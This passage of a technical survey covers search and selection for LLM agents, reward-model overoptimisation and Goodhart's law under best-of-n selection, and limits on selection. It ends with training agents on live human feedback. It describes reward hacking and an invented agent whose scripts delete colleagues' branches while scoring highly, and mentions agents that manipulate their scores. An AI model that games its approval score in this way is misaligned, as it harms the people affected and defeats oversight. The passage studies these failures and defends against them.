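Shared errors limit selection more than the number of candidates does. If four candidates each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong at only one step in 10,000. But candidates from the same model tend to share its misunderstandings. If the agent has misread the request in a way that spoils all four at 5% of steps, even a perfect selector completes only about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰).

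The agent could also spend its 40 proposals on four complete attempts. At least one would succeed 82% of the time, so no selector could do better by choosing among them. Choosing at each step has a higher maximum success rate because it can combine good steps that would otherwise be split across attempts. But a finished result is often easier to judge than a single step, and agents can repair many real mistakes, as when a web agent clicks the wrong link and goes back.

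### Looking several steps ahead

An action that looks second-best now may lead to a better result, so some methods keep several options open. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, describe the version of beam search that they use to guide agents:

1. The agent samples W₁ × W₂ first actions.
2. A model scores the states that they lead to.
3. The program keeps the W₁ best states and drops the rest.
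4. From each remaining state, the agent samples W₂ next actions, which again gives W₁ × W₂ candidates.
5. Scoring, dropping and sampling continue until every remaining branch has ended.

With W₁ and W₂ both set to 5, the agent considers 25 candidates at each step, so a ten-step task takes about 250 proposals instead of 10.

Beam search still drops a good branch if its early steps score badly. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a web page but must first leave the page to log in. They train an outcome evaluator to predict two quantities. One is promise, written Q(s, a), which is the expected final result after action a in state s. The other is progress, the change in promise since the previous action:

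progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The training loss is the sum of the squared errors in both. The agents did worse when the researchers removed the progress term. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) also uses the name AgentPRM, for a separate method that likewise trains an agent from outcome rewards.

Beam search gives every surviving branch the same number of new candidates. Monte Carlo tree search spends more effort on branches that look promising and on those it has barely tried. It repeats four operations: it follows the tree down to a promising leaf, adds new actions there, estimates their value, and passes the estimates back up the path. On the way down, it chooses at each state s the action a with the highest value of

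Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average estimate from earlier visits, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c sets how strongly it favours neglected actions. An example with invented figures has c = 1 and ten visits so far:

| Action | Average estimate | Times tried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 |
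| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82 |

The search tries C next, even though its average is the lowest, because one trial is weak evidence. If C earns 0.3 again, its total falls to about 1.40 and the search tries B next.

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) adapts this method to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A prompted model supplies the scores, so neither human approval nor training on outcomes guides the search. The model compares all the candidate actions from one state, along with their results. Scoring each candidate separately reduced the success rate from 64.3% to 58.0%. The search also records the best estimate found beneath an action instead of the average, because the agent needs only one path that works. Using the average reduced the success rate to 45.4%. However, when the search keeps only the best estimate, a single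 score that is too high can make a bad branch look good.

*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft system for research on the web, uses a prompted model to rate the value, uncertainty and risk of each option as low, medium or high. The program converts these ratings to 0, 1 or 2 and picks the option with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. The agent may continue a branch, try an alternative, or abandon a branch and return to an earlier point. It scored 56.3 on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult research questions, and 8.3 points lower when it could not abandon branches and return to earlier points.

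### When an action cannot be undone

Tree search requires a way to return to an earlier state. A chess program does this by copying the board. Agent Alpha executes several actions from the same state and compares the results, so it needs a test computer whose earlier state it can rebuild. Tang and colleagues list faulty rebuilding among the three main causes of Agent Alpha's remaining failures. On a live server, an agent would have to carry out the deletion to explore the branch "delete everything that matches this pattern".

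The agent then has to compare actions before it runs them. Web-Shepherd scores a proposed action without seeing its result. Caper, the permission system that tries commands in an isolated copy of the files, gets real results safely, but only for effects that stay inside the copy. The remaining option is to predict the result.

*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) applies this approach to agents that answer research questions by searching the web and reading pages. The agent proposes several actions, and a simulator trained on about 700,000 real tool calls and their responses predicts what each would return. A second model, the estimator, scores the record of the task so far with each predicted response added. The agent runs only the chosen action, and only the real response stays in the record. In the experiments, the search looked one step ahead because simulation errors can distort the ranking.

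The estimator learned from outcomes. Its training label for the state at step t of an attempt that ended at step T was

G = 0.95^(T − t) × R

where R is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. A state two steps before the end of a correct attempt gets 0.90, a state ten steps before the end gets 0.60, and every state in a failed attempt gets 0. The label favours states that lead to a correct answer soon.

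The researchers measured each part's contribution on GAIA, the benchmark Mozannar and colleagues used to test Magentic-UI. The agents were two small Qwen models from Alibaba, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. They considered four candidates per decision, except in the first row.

| How the agent chooses | 4B agent | 9B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.6% | 22.3% |
| Runs all candidates, prompted scores | 16.5% | 44.7% |
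| Runs all candidates, outcome-trained scores | 38.8% | 45.6% |
| Runs only the chosen one, scores proposals alone | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| Runs only the chosen one, scores simulated results | 29.1% | 35.9% |

Simulated results improved performance by about five points over no results, and real results improved it by about ten more. Prompted scores worked nearly as well as trained ones for the 9B agent but barely helped the 4B agent.

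Seer's tools only search and read, so the actions it discarded would have cost money but done no damage. Deletions can do damage that a simulator might not predict. A simulator trained on past Git commands would probably learn to predict the message that a branch has been deleted, but that message is the same whether or not a colleague still needs the branch. The scorer would have to find out from another source whether the colleague needs it.

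### How much guided search gains

The success rates below come from each benchmark's own test of whether the agent completed the task. They don't measure whether a user would have approved of how it did so.

| System and agent | Source of scores | Benchmark | Comparison | With search | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o-mini | Experts' actions | WebArena-lite | 23.6% (no search) | 34.5% | 5 per step |
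| Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o | Experts' actions | WebArena-lite | 31.5% (no search) | 39.4% | 5 per step |
| AgentPRM, Qwen2.5-3B | Task outcomes | WebShop | 46.0% (no search) | 76.0% | up to 64 per step |
| AgentRM, Llama-3-8B | Task outcomes | Nine agent tasks | 52.7 (no search) | 63.3 | 25 per step |
| Seer, Qwen3.5-4B | Task outcomes | GAIA | 13.6% (no search) | 41.7% | 32 per decision, simulated |
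| Agent Alpha, GPT-5-mini | Prompted model | OSWorld | 54.3% (best of three attempts) | 64.3% | 5 per expansion, up to 20 rounds |

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of improvement test-time scaling. It typically leaves the agent's model unchanged, so every task requires the extra computation again.

Web-Shepherd is the only system in the table whose scores come from people's choices, even if indirectly. With it, GPT-4o-mini completed 18 more of WebArena-lite's 165 web tasks, and GPT-4o completed 13 more. But on the tasks that used GitLab, a site for sharing code, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56% to 47%, a loss of three tasks.

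When a prompted GPT-4o-mini did the scoring instead, GPT-4o's overall success fell from 31.5% to 26.7%. The worked example leads us to expect such a drop when the selector is less reliable than the agent's own first choice. A separate test of how often a scorer ranked the expert's action above four others at every step of a task supports that explanation. The larger version of Web-Shepherd did so for 85% of the WebArena tasks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each using a checklist, did so for 15%. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini as a scorer.

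The largest gains come from scorers trained on task outcomes. Xi and colleagues trained one such scorer, AgentPRM, on attempts at the same kinds of task it was later tested on. With it, the Qwen2.5-3B agent improved by 30 points on WebShop, an online shop. The agent's average reward in BabyAI, a grid world with spoken-style instructions, rose from 67.4 to 89.8, and its success rate in TextCraft, a crafting game, rose from 29.8% to 56.7%. All three environments are simulated and have a clear goal. The quality of the scorer mattered more than the amount of search. With a scorer trained only to judge complete attempts, widening the search made a smaller agent worse on WebShop.

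AgentRM is a better test of whether scores carry over to new tasks, because Xia and colleagues trained it on three kinds of task and tested it on nine. Using AgentRM to choose the best of five complete attempts raised the average score from 52.7 to 61.5, and beam search with 25 candidates per step added another 1.8 points. These averages combine success rates with measures of partial progress. Prompting the 8B agent's underlying model to act as the judge instead gave 52.1, slightly worse than no search.

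The scorer was trained on attempts by an 8B model, but it also raised a 70B model's average score from 62.4 to 74.9. Such transfer isn't reliable on every task. With a 14B Qwen model, it raised the overall average by seven points but cut the score on a set of database questions from 80.0 to 48.3.

Agent Alpha was compared with Agent S3, which already chose the best of three complete attempts, so its gain is over another selection method. Both used GPT-5-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The average time for a solved task rose from 313 seconds to 1,117. More candidates helped up to about five per expansion, after which the gains levelled off. With the stronger GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha reached 77.3%.

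Seer hardly increased the number of real tool calls, but each decision required 32 proposals, 32 predictions and 32 scores. The simulator and the estimator are both built on a 9B model, which is larger than the 4B agent they guide. Their size alone doesn't explain the result, because a 9B agent without search scored 22.3% and the guided 4B agent scored 41.7%. In 14 of the 40 combinations of agent and benchmark that Zhou and colleagues tested, a search with fewer candidates beat the widest one.

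AgentRM helped larger agents more, adding 2.9 points for a 1B agent, 8.8 for an 8B agent and 12.6 for a 70B agent, while Seer's gain on GAIA shrank from 28 points for a 4B agent to 4 points for a 397B agent. The probability that at least one candidate is right may explain both patterns. If each of four candidates is independently right with probability p, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is the highest success rate a selector can reach.

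| Chance that one candidate is right | Chance that at least one of four is right | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 14 points |
| 40% | 87% | 47 points |
| 90% | 99.99% | 10 points |

Ranking candidates helps most with agents of middling ability, because a weak agent rarely proposes anything worth selecting and a strong one usually gets it right the first time.

Most of these agents are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger agents leave less room for improvement at each step, but they also take on longer tasks. An agent that picks a right action 99% of the time completes only 13% of tasks that need 200 right actions in a row. A selector that raised the agent's accuracy per action to 99.9% would raise completion to 82%. But the selector would have to pick a right action more than 99% of the time to help at all.

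## How heavy selection exploits errors in an approval model

An approval model can score nearly every candidate accurately and still be wrong about the one it ranks first. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so choosing the highest score favours both kinds of candidate.

Suppose the true quality of an agent's candidates has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the approval model's score adds an independent error that varies just as much. The errors average 0 across all candidates, but the top score among 16 candidates averages about 2.5, and half of that is error. Among 256 candidates, the top score averages about 4.0, and half is again error. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually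 overestimated the item's value.

More selection still helps in this example, because the average quality of the chosen candidate rises from 1.25 to 2.0. More selection does harm when the model badly overrates a rare kind of candidate. Suppose an agent writes scripts to clean up old branches. In 99% of cases, the script is harmless, its quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model scores it correctly. The other 1% of scripts also delete colleagues' branches, by an indirect method absent from the model's training data. Their true quality is −1, but they leave the repository so tidy that the model gives them the top score of 1.

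| Candidates | Chance of choosing a harmful script | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | −0.85 |

This is overoptimisation: true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The model's accuracy is 99% in every row.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Both examples illustrate Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) discuss the law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

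In regressional Goodhart, the score is true quality plus noise, so selection partly picks out noise. If quality X and noise Z both follow bell curves around 0, candidates with score s have an average quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, the average true value at score s is s/2. This average rises with s however large the noise is, so this kind of noise reduces the benefit of selecting for a higher s but cannot make the result worse.

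In extremal Goodhart, selection picks candidates unlike those the approval model was trained on, and among these candidates high scores no longer correlate with high quality. The scripts that delete colleagues' branches are one example. Gao and colleagues give another: if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the model rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful programmers tend to comment their scripts, so a model may learn to score comments highly. Selection then produces scripts with more comments that aren't written any more carefully.

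Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that actively manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To see where true quality starts to fall, someone has to judge the chosen answers at every level of selection, which is expensive if the judges are people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

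1. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold evaluator picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller approval models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
4. An approval model selected the best of n new answers, and the gold evaluator scored the one it had selected.

The gold score first rose with n and then fell. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far selection had moved the agent from its original policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

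KL = average of log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) over answers y from the new policy

The divergence is 0 if selection changes nothing, and grows as selection favours answers that the original policy seldom gives. The usual figure for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, counted from 0 at n = 1, follows

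R(d) = d(a − bd)

In the formula, a reflects how much selection gains at first, and b reflects how quickly the model's errors offset that gain. The researchers attribute b mostly to extremal errors. They chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the curve gives:

| Candidates (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
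|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The peak is at d = a/2b, or about 43 candidates. The curve then declines slowly because d grows only with the square root of log n. An agent that considers 256 candidates instead of 43 does six times the computation and loses 0.06, so moderate overshooting on this curve mainly wastes computation. The script example falls much faster because one kind of error dominates completely.

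Larger approval models and more training comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the approval models predicted the gold evaluator's choices little better than chance. A larger policy (6 billion parameters) gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold evaluator was a model of human judgement, so the experiment leaves out cases where people approve of the wrong thing. The evaluator was also a neural network of the same family as the approval models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such models resemble one another, which may make the results less applicable to real human approval.

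*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound and not the exact value. Its example is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon gives the better answer nearly every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 4.55 at n = 256 and keeps growing.

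The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n attempts. This is usually true of long texts, such as those Gao and colleagues studied. But an agent choosing its next shell command may propose the same command in five of eight attempts, and the formula then overstates how far selection has shifted the agent's choices.

### When best-of-n is safe

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as n grows: it may improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. They also present a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, whatever the relation between score and quality. That seems too strong. Suppose answers are middling in general, poor in the top 5% by score, excellent in the top 0.1% and poor again in the top millionth. As n grows, average quality falls, rises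 and falls again. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction only once as the score increases. A developer who sees improvement at n = 16 and n = 64 therefore can't rule out a later decline.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that safety depends on coverage, meaning how readily the original policy π already produces the answers of some better policy π*. They measure it as

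C = average of π*(y) / π(y) over answers y from π*

If the better policy always gives one excellent answer, and the agent gives that answer one time in ten, C is 10. Now let quality range from 0 to 1, and let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the score on the agent's ordinary answers. Once n is large enough relative to C, the most that best-of-n can fall short of the better policy is, leaving out constants and a logarithm,

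C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was. An error too rare to matter in the agent's ordinary behaviour can then decide the outcome. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01:

| Candidates | C/n | ε√n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
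| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A total of 1 or more provides no guarantee. These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow with √n in some problems. Best-of-n is therefore safest when the agent often proposes good actions, the scorer is accurate and n is moderate. However, the right n varies between requests and may be impossible to know in practice.

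In their experiments, the effect of heavy selection depended strongly on the reward model. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and a reward model chose one of 8,192 answers to each problem. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than for a single unselected answer when the reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, and 13.1% higher when it had 7 billion.

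The amount of human feedback sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve, that the gain over the original policy can grow no faster than

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted divergence and M is the number of comparisons relevant to the task. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the original policy brings more risk and no further guaranteed gain. Extra data also raises the ceiling slowly. A thousandfold increase, from 1,000 comparisons to a million, raises it by only about 41%. The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

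### Agents that select at every step

All these experiments selected among complete answers. An agent may instead select an action at each of many steps, which creates more chances for a harmful error. In the script example, four candidates is close to the best number for a single choice and carries a 4% chance of harm. Over 20 such choices, the chance of at least one harmful script is 55%, compared with 18% for an agent that takes its first proposal each time. If no mistake can be undone, the best number of candidates for one choice may be too many for a long task.

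Few studies have measured overoptimisation in multi-step agents, and the most direct measurements come from simulated robots. Wider search also sometimes reduced success in experiments with web and research agents, but most of the scorers in those experiments were trained on task outcomes rather than approval.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) is the closest test of this effect. At each step, a planner samples 256 sequences of 20 actions, all variations on what a policy trained by imitation would do. An approval model scores the sequences, the planner averages them with more weight on higher scores, and the robot carries out the first action of that average. In gentle search the weights are nearly equal, and in hard search the top-scoring sequences get almost all the weight.

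In one task, which was to open a drawer, a researcher compared 300 pairs of video clips and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could tell apart. The approval model trained on these labels was 97% accurate on comparisons held back from training. The imitating policy alone opened the drawer in all 10 runs and gentle search opened it in all 20, but hard search opened it in none of 20. In a recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

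The trouble seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the model learned from all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when it learned only from the other 245, also in their true order. A planner compares small variations on one movement, so it depends on close distinctions that an accuracy figure based on clear cases doesn't test.

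Bakshi and Bose found the same gap with labels from a program. A model trained on 500 of those labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true values.

Within each task, true performance roughly followed a curve of the same form as Gao and colleagues', although the starting slope differed. Two walking robots improved and then got worse, the drawer task and a plate-sliding task got worse from the start, and a window-opening task improved throughout. Errors in the approval model caused only some of the losses. One of the walking robots also did worse under hard search when the planner used the true score, apparently because it planned only 20 steps ahead, which was too few to foresee a fall.

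*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator with deliberate errors as the scorer, so its results concern imperfect scores in general, not learned approval. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions at a time, and the scorer weighed progress against safety. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. More candidates helped on average, but the errors removed about half the gain possible with a perfect scorer.

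Some tasks went much worse than the average. In one, the robot's success rate at handing over a can of soda fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers picked out such tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and each figure is based on only ten runs.

A veto did not remove the problem. Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every action the scorer predicted to be unsafe before choosing among the rest. On the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe actions that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger candidate set contained more unsafe actions that the scorer predicted to be safe, and a veto based on the same predictions cannot catch those.

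### Limits on selection and their costs

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer candidates, and there is a theoretical argument for this kind of restraint. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

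The practical difficulty is choosing how much selection to apply. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n, the number of candidate answers to choose from, using a sample of answers with both approval scores and true quality ratings. Those ratings must come from a trusted judge, such as a slower and more capable model. Using the same n for every request also gives up gains on requests where the approval model is reliable.

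Another option is to keep all the candidates but follow the scores less strictly. Soft best-of-n selects a candidate with score r with probability proportional to e^(λr), so a smaller λ brings the choice closer to random. In the robot experiments with 75 candidates, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% for one type of scoring error, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% for another. But the agent also sometimes passes over the top-scoring candidate when its score is accurate.

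Developers can also subtract a penalty for distance from the original policy, so that the agent maximises the score minus β × KL. The penalty discourages good answers that the original policy rarely produces, and it may bring little benefit. When Gao and colleagues added it during reinforcement learning, it worked like stopping training earlier, and the gold score at any given distance was no better. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

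Huang and colleagues use a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which penalises very large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. Their method, a form of pessimism, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (r − t)/β)

where r is the score, β controls the caution and t is a threshold that makes the weights average 1. The weights grow in proportion to the score above the threshold, whereas a KL penalty makes them grow exponentially. For a fixed β, the method's guarantee holds no matter how many candidates the agent generates. On the school mathematics problems, it turned the 5.6% loss with the smallest scorer into a 0.9% gain. With the largest scorer the gain was 12.4%, against 13.1% for ordinary best-of-n, a difference within the margin of error. These figures use the best β, which a developer would have to find.

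*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n. On the same benchmark, its method's accuracy kept improving as n grew, while that of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. According to the paper, too much caution can rule out better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar.

An ensemble combines several approval models and lowers a candidate's score when they disagree. Bakshi and Bose scored each candidate by the average of five models' scores minus their standard deviation. With 500 labels from a program, hard search opened the drawer in all 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for single models. With the human labels, it opened the drawer in 1 of 10. Models trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Every candidate also needs five scores instead of one.

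New labels can correct shared mistakes if they cover what the planner does. When half of the 500 labels came from the planner's own attempts, hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs with single models and in all 10 with the ensemble. However, someone has to provide those labels after the search has begun to go wrong, which is hard to accept if the attempts do real damage.

It also matters who checks the scores, because a person who shares the model's blind spot will confirm them. Bakshi and Bose had a person rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, then used the rankings to set the strength of the search. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, it opened in all 10, though the planner barely searched.

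A quantilizer limits selection by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the trusted distribution is, so if actions from that distribution cause harm c on average, the quantilizer's actions cause at most c/q on average.

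In the script example, with the agent's own proposals as the trusted distribution, the results are:

| Top fraction | Chance of choosing a harmful script | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 100% | −1.00 |

With q at 20%, the chance of harm stays near 5% whether the agent generates 100 scripts or 10,000, whereas best-of-n becomes more dangerous with each added script. The tradeoff is that the agent passes up most of its best-scoring scripts, even when their scores are correct.

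The table also illustrates a weakness that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly all at once. Choosing q well requires estimating how much harm the trusted distribution does, which is difficult when the harms are rare. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the restriction when it improves itself or builds another agent.

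The guarantee is also useful only if the original distribution rarely produces harmful actions. If the agent has misread "clean up old branches" and half of its scripts delete from the shared server, the guarantee for q = 20% allows up to five times that harm, so the agent could still choose a deleting script every time.

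## Training an agent on live human feedback

Limiting how hard an agent selects among its proposals doesn't improve those proposals. A person can improve them by watching the agent work and signaling approval or disapproval as it acts, while a learning algorithm updates the policy after each signal. Researchers developed this method on games and small robots, years before coding agents existed. Their algorithms differ mainly in how they interpret the trainer's approval.

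### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback its trainer would give for action a in state s. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features f, which are numbers that describe the state and the action. When the trainer gives feedback h, the program corrects the weights w in proportion to the error:

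w ← w + α · (h − Ĥ(s, a)) · f(s, a)

where α is the size of the step. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a). This is close to the rule of Christiano's approval-directed agent, with one trainer's key presses in place of an overseer's considered judgement. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay as they are, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

The agent doesn't need to try actions at random. When the trainer punishes a bad action, the feedback the agent predicts for that action eventually drops below what it predicts for another, and the agent tries the other action instead. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad.

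TAMER optimises myopically (γ = 0), because Knox and Stone expected an attentive trainer to judge each action with its long-term effects in mind. For example, a chess teacher may praise a quiet move because it will win a piece three moves later, and then praise the capture as well. An agent that added up the praise would count the capture twice when valuing the quiet move. *MONA* applies the same principle to the training of language models.

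Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where placing one piece counted as one action. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the real experiment. The results come from each person's third attempt at training an agent.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
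| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The agent learned much faster with human feedback, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

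The advantage was smaller on Mountain Car, a simpler task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Agents trained by 19 people beat a carefully tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts, but the two were about equal after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Counting approvals as evidence

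TAMER treats feedback as a number to predict. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. For each action in each state, it counts Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and computes

P(the action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

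Suppose the trainer is right 80% of the time and an action starts with even odds of being good. Each approval multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each disapproval divides them by 4. An action with three more approvals than disapprovals therefore has 64 to 1 odds of being good, a probability of about 98.5%.

The number of judgements needed rises steeply as the trainer becomes less reliable. At 80% accuracy, reaching a lead of three takes about five judgements on average. At 55%, a lead of three gives a probability of only 65%. Reaching 98.5% requires a lead of 21, which takes about 200 judgements.

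If only one action in a state can be the best, approval of one action is also evidence against the others. Advise therefore gives each action a weight of

C^(its own Δ) × (1 − C)^(the sum of the other actions' Δ)

It then multiplies these weights by the probabilities the agent has learned from its own experience. For example, an agent's experience might give action A a 30% chance of being best and action B a 70% chance. If A has a lead of three approvals and B has no labels, the combined probability that A is best is about 96%. The approvals would shift the probabilities less if the agent had strong evidence of its own.

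Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using feedback from a simulated teacher. The table shows Advise's gain over the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Feedback converted into reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Every action, always right | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 |
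| Half of actions, right 80% of the time | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Half of actions, right 80% of the time | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 |

When the teacher labelled only a tenth of the actions, Advise gained almost nothing, even though every label was right.

The formula also assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent. A programmer who has forgotten that colleagues use the shared server may approve the same deletion five times. At 80% accuracy, the formula gives a 99.9% chance that the deletion is right, but the five approvals provide little more evidence than one because they all rest on the same mistaken belief.

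### Feedback relative to current behaviour

Both methods assume that a trainer would judge the same action the same way at any point in training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent behaved earlier. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells. The dog's first two runs differed between participants, but on the third it always took a safe but roundabout route. Participants rated the first step of that third run differently, on a scale from −50 to 50, depending on what the dog had done before.

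| First two runs | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Straight through the forbidden cells | 9.8 |
| The same roundabout route | −18.3 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves this way, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average value of what the agent currently does in that state. In the branch-cleaning example, the invented values were −10.2 for deleting shared branches, 4 for deleting local branches by name, and 5.4 for listing the branches first. If the agent nearly always deletes shared branches, deleting local ones by name has an advantage of 14.2 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to list branches first, deleting local ones by name has an advantage of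 −1.4 and deserves mild criticism.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

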